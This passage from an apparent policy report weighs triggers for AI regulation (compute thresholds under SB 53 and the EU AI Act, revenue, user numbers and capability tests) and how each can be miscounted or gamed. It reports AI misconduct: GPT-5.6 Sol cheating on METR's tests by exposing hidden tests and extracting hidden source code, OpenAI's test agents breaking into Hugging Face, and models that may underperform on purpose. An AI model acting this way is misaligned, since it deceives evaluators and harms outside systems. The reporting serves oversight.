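| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |

Four of these models came out in January and February 2025. GPT-4.5 used over 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, yet it has the lowest score of the four. The scores are uncertain by several points and their ranges overlap, so they don't establish that R1 was better. But they show no sign of the large gap that a hundredfold difference in compute should have produced.

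A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Lowering it to 10^25 would have added Claude 3.7 Sonnet but still missed R1.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models are the clearest example of capability rising while training compute fell. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, though the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 came out six months later and scores about 12 points higher on the index.

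Epoch attributes this to reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training that rewards a model for solving problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. New methods then made the later training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training achieve the same result, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. If compute fell in proportion, a model that would once have needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need about 2.2 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but a small reinforcement learning stage adds little to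 the compute total even when it has a large effect on capability.

The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. Research spending therefore rose along with capability, while compute for the final training run fell. That favours the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, though one company over two years is weak evidence.

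Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary. Developers could increase reinforcement learning with little extra compute while it was a small part of the total, but once it became a large part, further increases would need much more. On that reasoning, GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

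### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested V4 Pro that month on nine benchmarks in five fields.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI (2026) had evaluated, but it was about eight months behind the leading American models. It performed about as well as GPT-5 and, if Epoch's estimates are right, used roughly a seventh of the compute.

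Whether the threshold failed here depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If the serious dangers come only from the newest abilities, such as those that appeared in the strongest models of spring 2026, missing V4 Pro matters little, because it lacked them. But if the abilities that GPT-5 had in August 2025 were already enough to help someone cause a catastrophe, the threshold failed, because anyone could download a model with those abilities and no compute threshold in force covered it.

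CAISI's tests measure how far V4 Pro was behind, but they do not establish which abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe. Supporters and critics of compute thresholds often disagree more about that question than about the compute figures.

### Which capability score to use

A capability trigger would judge V4 Pro by its results, whatever its training cost. The outcome would still depend heavily on the test. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 90 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 91 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the scores were 32, 46 and 71. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from part of the test.)

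A law with a threshold of 90 on the science test would have covered all three models, but a threshold of 40 on the cybersecurity test would have left out V4 Pro.

A model with a high general score is still likely to do well on most other tests, with some large exceptions. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its general capability index, although the index uses those benchmarks as inputs, which raises the figure. The lowest correlation was 0.46.

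How far V4 Pro appeared to trail its American rivals also depended on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included non-public tests, put the gap at eight months.

A test for a specific dangerous ability tracks that ability better than compute, revenue or user numbers can, but this advantage disappears for dangers that nobody has a good test for.

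### Compute at the time of use

A training total also leaves out the computing that a model uses to answer a question. For each token that it reads or writes, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter:

operations per task ≈ 2 × (active parameters) × (tokens processed)

A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 5 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it instead works through the problem for 50,000 tokens, trying approaches and correcting its mistakes, it needs 100 times as many operations and may succeed where the short answer fails. The model's parameter count and training compute are the same in both cases.

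Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result, which works well when success is easy to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If one in ten were its true success rate, 20 independent attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). The simulation had no active defenders, but against a real company, a failed attempt might raise the alarm and make the next one harder.

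Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. For the model with 50 billion active parameters, that is about 10^19 operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations, or 450,000 times as many. A day of heavy use could therefore be well within the budget of someone who could never afford to train such a model.

A law cannot solve this by adding the compute used after release to the training total, because the developer doesn't know before release how much compute each user will devote to a task. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act has this weakness, because it counts the cumulative compute used for a model's training. He thinks that phrase would have to be read quite broadly to cover the source of reasoning models' ability. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if progress depends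 less on pre-training, so regulators could no longer rely on watching a few known firms.

Caputo's essay makes an argument but does not measure the gains, and test results suggest that they have limits. In the same simulated network, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled even though it had tokens left. Using more computing when a model runs helps it make full use of its abilities, but a stronger model may still get further with the same amount.

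A model's capability score can depend on how much compute it uses during the test. Regulators can partly allow for this by testing models with generous compute budgets. They cannot correct a training compute threshold in the same way, because two models trained with the same amount of compute may benefit very differently from extra compute when they are run.

### How far open-weight models are behind

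Four measurements from 2026 compare open-weight (downloadable) models with the leading closed ones. One is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and the latest is from *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's findings.

| Measurement | What it covered | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro; nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
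| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight model each day; general index | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro; cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3; cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The definition of catching up explains part of the difference. Epoch AI measured the lag on each day by finding the most recent date when the best available model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This gave a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model must score higher outright.

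AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated attacks it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there were fewer simulations. It had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI warns that the newer result does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

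Kimi K3, released later in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leaders. In a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

Models that trail the frontier by several months can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

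### What the lag means for revenue and user tests

A revenue or user test can cover the large companies where a dangerous ability is likely to appear first. Their models also reach the most people, so strict duties on these companies would prevent some harm. But after roughly four to eight months, someone may be able to download a model with the same ability. Whoever runs it may have no revenue and no other users, and the developer that released it may be too small to meet either test.

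California's revenue test can take almost 12 months to cover a new laboratory, and OpenAI's deadline under the EU's user test comes about 15 months after ChatGPT passed the threshold. An open-weight model could match the covered model within either period, which makes slow triggers much less useful.

A company-wide duty can still help during the lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when cyber defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A law requiring leading developers to report new abilities promptly would give everyone else more warning, though it could not stop a smaller company from reproducing them.

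User numbers can also track capability for a while. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models, it found that they trailed American models in both performance and adoption. It also found security shortcomings, which a user count doesn't measure. A model with fewer users and weaker protection may therefore pose more risk than regulators would infer from its user count.

### Danger before release and sales

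In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

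The attack began in OpenAI's own test, so it didn't depend on how many people used ChatGPT or how much they paid. A laboratory with equally capable agents but no product could have caused the same damage, and neither a revenue threshold nor a user threshold would have covered that laboratory.

OpenAI, the company responsible, is far above the revenue threshold in California's law, so a threshold of that kind would cover it. The incident is better evidence about cause, because the danger came from the agents' abilities and the conditions of the test rather than from sales.

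The attack is also a real example of the timing problem with capability triggers. A duty to contain the agents would have come too late if it had begun only after testers found the dangerous ability.

### The missing data

As of October 2026, no public estimate of training compute was known for the closed frontier models released that year. Epoch AI's data, which run to May, give no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison between compute and capability therefore relies on open-weight models and closed models from 2025 or earlier. If the leading developers have returned to much larger training runs, compute may separate them from their followers better than the 2025 figures suggest.

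Even with complete compute figures, researchers could only measure how well compute tracks test scores. Lawmakers want to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to compare with any metric. Suppose developers release 60 frontier models and none causes a catastrophe. If the models are treated as independent, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance per model is below about 5 percent. That estimate is far too imprecise to show whether models above a threshold are more dangerous than those below it.

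More useful evidence would come from testing a broad range of models, including cheap and open-weight models below every current threshold, for the same dangerous abilities. The testers would need to switch off safeguards where they could and try several levels of inference compute. Developers would have to give them each model's training compute, with pre-training and reinforcement learning listed separately, and their own research spending, revenue and user numbers on the date of the test.

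Researchers could then count how many dangerous models each metric missed and how many harmless ones it covered. If almost every model that tested as dangerous had used more than 10^26 operations, the case for compute would be strong despite its weak record in early 2025. If many had used fewer, lowering the threshold might help, but only if it did not cover many more harmless models. Reports of near misses, such as an agent that escaped a test but did little damage, would add evidence without the need to wait for a catastrophe.

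## Whether each metric can be counted, checked and gamed

*Legal Considerations* describes compute as a metric that people can readily measure, monitor and verify. This is true of a single training run, where an engineer need only multiply parameters by tokens. But many developers now build a model using several runs, text that other models wrote, and sometimes a stronger model as its teacher. They have to decide which of these to include in the training compute they report, and two honest engineers can get different totals for the same model if they follow different rules.

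### What counts as training compute

Under SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology is reviewing, the compute total "shall include" the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That wording leaves open whether anything else counts.

The EU has more detailed rules for its own threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex lists examples of what to include and exclude.

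*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a stricter standard that counts all the compute a developer uses on a project, even if the finished model could in theory have existed without it. They argue that developers would move work into any activity the rules exempted.

The two standards largely agree on synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to select the 10. It does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is already public, since a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

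The Commission and Casper and colleagues disagree about whether to count abandoned training runs. The Commission leaves out computing that improves a model only through lessons people learn, which would exempt most failed experiments. Casper and colleagues argue that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions are part of how they got a good model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended in 2024 that developers leave out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues think would let companies omit a substantial part of their work.

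Counting rules also differ on safety training. The Commission counts any computing that directly changes the model's parameters, including training that teaches it to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if it does not also make the model more capable, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skimp on it. The developer would have to justify the exemption in a form that an auditor could check, because companies can present ordinary improvements as safety work.

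The next table applies the rules to one hypothetical model. It lists compute in units of 10^25 operations, so a total of 10 reaches the American threshold.

| Stage | Computing | Stages named in SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for ability | 1.0 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
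| Fine-tuning only to refuse dangerous requests | 0.2 | Counted | Counted | Exempt |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.5 | Not named | Counted | Counted |
| Abandoned training runs | 1.3 | Not named | Exempt | Counted |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 3.0 | Not named | Exempt | Counted |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.2 | Not named | Exempt | Exempt |
| Total counted | | 7.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

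The model exceeds 10^26 operations only under the strictest rule. All three totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the choice of rule would not affect whether this model crosses it.

The source of the teacher model matters too. Casper and colleagues exempt resources that other developers have released for free, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and anyone else could use them. If the teacher in the table were another company's downloadable model, the total under their method would fall to 9.8, just below the threshold. A developer might try to qualify for the exemption by releasing its own teacher first, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the new project began.

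### Teacher models

The largest disputed item in the table is the teacher model. For example, DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues call this figure misleading because DeepSeek used distillation from its more powerful R1 model to improve V3 but left the cost of training R1 out of the total.

Under the Commission's rules, a developer that distils a model by training it on private text from a teacher model counts the computing used to generate the text, but not the computing used to train the teacher. For example, training a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Generating a trillion tokens of text with that teacher takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 10^24 in all. The rule therefore counts only about 1 percent of the computing used to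 train the teacher and generate the text.

Counting the teacher's compute in full also has a drawback. One teacher can train dozens of students, and each would exceed 10^26 operations on paper, even a small phone model that can do very little. If the teacher exceeded the threshold, its developer would already be a frontier developer under SB 53, so exempting the teacher's compute from the student's total would matter less. The exemption matters more when the teacher is below the threshold, as in the table, or belongs to someone else.

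A legislature could count part of the teacher model's compute toward the student model's total, or count all of it only when the student performs nearly as well as the teacher in tests. Either rule requires the developer to disclose the teacher. Casper and colleagues propose a report that lists each activity with its estimates and exemptions, and an auditor could check it for teachers the developer left out.

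They would also count the computing used to answer queries that a developer buys from another company, estimating it if the seller doesn't disclose the figure. This would add little to the total. Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 29 million exchanges from its models. If each ran to 2,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the exchanges took about 10^22 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the American threshold. Testing the abilities of a model trained on these exchanges could detect what it gained from them, which counting queries could not do.

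### Building on another company's model

Fine-tuning makes it less clear whose compute to count. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

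A model could exceed the European compute threshold without any company ordinarily having to treat it as one with systemic risk. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The Commission counts the training behind any parameters that a developer reuses, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the original developer never reached the threshold, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide otherwise, and it can also designate models below the threshold.

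California's wording is less clear, though one more sentence in the statute could fix that. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post from before the bill became law, reads the bill as placing no obligations on companies that customise a model someone else trained. A commenter objected that the bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the second company's total is 2 × 10^25 by the post's interpretation and 1.1 × 10^26 by the commenter's.

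Companies might also deliberately split a project, with one training the base model and another finishing it. Casper and colleagues would treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer and add up their compute.

### Checking the total

A developer can estimate its compute earlier than it can know any other trigger metric except planned spending. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run and to give notice within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must state the number of operations to two significant figures and explain the estimation method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring how much compute it actually uses.

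The Commission also allows compute to be calculated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. Cloud companies record the number of chips and the time, and manufacturers publish peak speeds, but utilisation depends on how well the developer's software runs. If 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second run for 116 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 10^26 operations. At 30 percent, the total is 7.5 × 10^25. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to report low utilisation. Regulators could assume a standard rate and require evidence from any developer that claims a lower one.

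The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations and stay within that margin even if the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A law could remove the temptation to choose favourable assumptions by requiring notice whenever the top of the error range exceeds the threshold.

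The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. If it gave less weight to lower-precision operations, developers could reduce their total by training with less precise numbers, which also lets a chip do more operations in the same time.

All of these checks depend on someone outside the company seeing its records. The Commission can demand information, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public sees much less and has no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

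A second trigger can make a false or incomplete count less useful to a developer trying to avoid the law. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written text is expensive but takes almost no computing, while machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot. A developer could mix the two to stay below a single threshold. They propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the law. SB 1047 required both, so a developer could have escaped it by staying below either one. Cost is also easier to audit when a developer buys services from a supplier that does not disclose how much computing it used.

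### What counts as revenue

Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, but the word has several meanings. Gross revenue is everything a company earns from sales before subtracting costs. SB 53 uses this measure, but its definition does not specify how to treat sales through a partner.

Customers can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that sales through cloud partners came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that the partners' fees were roughly $351 million. Anthropic records the fees as an expense, so its revenue includes them.

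The fees don't affect Anthropic's status, but they could affect a smaller developer's. Suppose a company's customers pay $520 million a year, half of it through a cloud partner that keeps 16 percent of what it handles. The fees come to about $42 million. The company is above California's $500 million threshold if it reports the full amount, but below it if it reports only the $478 million it receives. A law can prevent this dispute by defining revenue as what customers pay.

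AI-derived revenue, the measure in Anthropic's proposal, is harder to calculate when a company also sells other things. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software has to decide how much of each subscription to attribute to the assistant. With 20 million subscribers at $30 a month, it would earn $7.2 billion a year. Its AI revenue would be $360 million if it attributed 5 percent to the assistant and $720 million if it attributed 10 percent, and it could defend either figure. Counting all revenue from any product that includes the model would remove this choice, but would also count some ordinary software sales as AI revenue.

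Measuring research spending requires a similar division, between frontier research and other engineering. A laboratory that gets discounted chips from an investor would also report lower spending than a rival doing the same work. SB 1047 dealt with discounts by valuing computing at average market prices, and a law based on spending could do the same.

### Affiliates and outsourcing

Whether an investor counts as an affiliate depends on how control is defined. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells its models. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon's economic stake is roughly 9 percent, according to Hindustan Times. A stake that small would not normally give a shareholder control, so Amazon's revenue would not count as Anthropic's.

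The same distinction could exempt a young laboratory that depends on a much richer company for money and computing. Lawmakers could count the revenue of any investor that holds more than a set share of the laboratory or can veto its main decisions. They would have to set that share high enough to exclude investors such as a pension fund with a small holding, which has no say in how the laboratory trains its models.

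*More on SB 53* points out that a large company could also avoid the test by having a smaller one do the regulated work. A retailer with billions in sales could pay an independent laboratory with $50 million in revenue to train a model for it. The laboratory would have only SB 53's lighter duties, and the retailer might have none because it did not train the model. The EU's AI Act addresses this by defining a provider to include a company that has a model developed for it and offers the model under its own name.

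### The delay in a preceding-year test

A company learns its annual revenue only after the year ends. Investors in fast-growing companies therefore often use a run rate, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* defines as an estimate of annual revenue based on monthly or quarterly results. If a company has $80 million in revenue in December, its run rate is $960 million, even if it had almost none earlier in the year.

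Anthropic's run rate was nearly $1 billion in December 2024 and $3 billion by the end of May 2025, according to Reuters figures in Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Its actual revenue for 2024 was only $386 million, based on the IPO filing reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

SB 53 applies its $500 million threshold to a company's revenue in the preceding year. If the law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have counted as below the threshold all year, even though it earned $1.16 billion in the first half and $4.59 billion over the full year. The heavier duties would have begun only in January 2026. SB 53 happened to take effect that month, so the delay did not exempt Anthropic from anything in practice.

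A revenue test based on the latest 12 months, updated every quarter, would have covered Anthropic by the end of June 2025. A run rate might have covered it sooner, but a single large contract in one month could push a small company over the threshold by mistake. A spending test would have covered Anthropic earliest. Adding its 2024 revenue to its operating loss of $2.98 billion gives operating costs of about $3.4 billion. Not all of that was research, but a threshold of $1 billion in research spending would probably have covered the company that year.

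Outsiders could not check Anthropic's revenue until its filing became public in the autumn of 2026. Before then, most of the figures they had were run rates from unnamed sources. A private company can keep its accounts confidential for years, so a regulator that uses a revenue test needs the power to demand them.

### California's list of large companies

California has already tried to identify companies above a revenue threshold for two climate disclosure laws it passed in 2023. Both laws apply to companies that do business in the state, SB 253 to those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and SB 261 to those with more than $500 million. Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update* notes that neither law defined "revenue" or "do business in California", so the California Air Resources Board had to propose definitions.

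In September 2025 the board published a preliminary list of companies that the laws might cover and asked for corrections. It later acknowledged that the list was incomplete and possibly inaccurate. Companies missing from it still have to work out for themselves whether the laws apply.

The board settled on gross receipts as defined in California's tax code, and told companies they could take the number from their tax filings. A parent company includes a subsidiary's revenue if the two file state taxes as a single business. The regulator therefore gets a figure that companies already report to another agency and would risk penalties for falsifying, and an AI law could use the same definition.

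The board's choice of which year's revenue to count would also suit AI badly. To decide whether the climate laws cover a company, it uses the lower of the company's revenues in the two previous fiscal years, even though the statutes refer only to the prior year. This protects a company that has one unusually good year. Under the same rule, SB 53's heavier duties would not have applied to Anthropic at any point in 2026, because its 2024 revenue was below $500 million. Using the higher of the two years would cover a growing company sooner and prevent a brief fall in sales from ending its duties.

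Listing frontier developers should still be much easier. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with more than $500 million in sales in 2024, and very few of them train frontier models. The regulator could start with the compute threshold and request financial accounts only from developers that exceed it.

### Staying just below the threshold

A company can also respond to a threshold by actually staying smaller. *More on SB 53* warns that size thresholds distort growth in this way and points to France, where passing 50 employees brings new obligations. Economists can look for this effect by counting firms of each size. If many more firms have 49 employees than the overall pattern predicts, and too few have 50 or 51, some are probably avoiding the threshold. The count alone can't show whether they stopped hiring, split into smaller firms or underreported their headcount.

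A developer's incentive to stay below a revenue threshold depends on the cost of the duties above it. If SB 53's heavier duties cost a developer $5 million a year, and the developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it would need $25 million in extra sales to pay for them. A developer that expects revenue between $500 million and $525 million would make more profit by staying just below the $500 million threshold.

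A fast-growing laboratory has little reason to hold its revenue below a threshold. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and at that rate a company goes from $500 million to $525 million in about a week. A company growing at 3 percent a year takes about 20 months. Revenue thresholds are therefore more likely to influence established companies in slower-growing industries, which seldom train frontier models.

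A large cut in compute weakens a model, but a small cut to stay below a threshold can have little effect. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could avoid SB 53 by cutting it to 9.9 × 10^25. On the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, this would raise the model's loss by only about 0.3 percent.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold by adding duties gradually, so that no single step costs a developer much. They can also let a regulator apply the duties to a model below the threshold, as the EU does, so that staying under it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

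### Test scores

User counts depend on how a company treats bots, repeat visitors and multiple devices, but capability scores can vary even more with the method. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated. In some attempts, it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

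| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A law with a 50-hour threshold would have exempted the model under METR's standard method and covered it under the other two. Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheated task as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved it honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

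METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator applying a fixed statutory score could not combine evidence in this way. For a law about cyberattacks, the cheating might be useful evidence, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software takes some of the same skill as a cyberattack.

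The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can also change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, but its best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed for the model. That run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard harness.

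The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness carries forward the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The lowest score on that harness, 96.7 percent with the reasoning setting turned off, was far above the highest score on the standard harness.

ARC Prize publishes the standard-harness score to compare models under the same conditions, and the other score to show what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Readers can easily confuse the two. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 percent beside an older model's 7.8 percent without explaining that the scores came from different harnesses.

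OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping private reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and argues that tests should use the settings in OpenAI's own products. A developer advertising its model has good reason to ask for the most favourable harness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9 percent figure. If a high score triggered legal duties, the same developer would have a reason to prefer the standard harness.

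To prevent that, a law could require evaluators to use the strongest setup the developer offers its customers and to count the highest verified score. It could also require them to set the computing budget and the rules for handling cheating before anyone sees the results. The questions should stay secret so developers can't train on them, but the method can be public. A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it underperform, so evaluators need enough access to look for signs of either.

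Independent evaluators don't always have a secure right to that access or to publish their findings. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself without first negotiating such an agreement.

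## How thresholds go out of date, and who may change them

In early 2025 a training run of 10^26 operations was among the largest in the world, but by 2030 it may be ordinary. A fixed compute threshold can therefore come to cover more and more models that are far behind the leaders. It can also miss models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind, because developers are learning to get the same abilities from less compute.

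### More models above a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the first trend. The median of its three scenarios has about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
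|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year, which depends on how much a company spends on hardware, how much computing a dollar buys and how long training lasts. For example, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year.

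Epoch next estimates how far other models will trail the largest one in training compute. Since 2010, a few models each year have come close to the maximum, while most have used far less. Epoch scales that pattern to the projected maximum, samples the expected number of models from it and counts those above the threshold. The researchers then checked how much electricity all this training would need. It was too much in their first version, so they cut the median cluster cost for 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

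The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. It counts models built on the same main training run as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single model. A law that treated each modified version as a new model would cover more models.

Raising the threshold postpones the problem without solving it. The median scenario has more than 100 models above 10^27 operations by 2030 as well.

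The forecast is hard to check because few developers publish their compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Its later figures also put GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above 10^26. That makes at least four, compared with the 10 forecast for the start of 2026.

The shortfall may be due to secrecy. For many closed models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a test on Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Epoch's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixth of its later estimate.

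Developers may also have held back from larger runs. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Frontier training compute had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies have been using a lot of compute for experiments that compare training methods, partly to be confident in a method before paying for a long run.

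Chip supply could slow the trend too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles annually, which cannot go on indefinitely.

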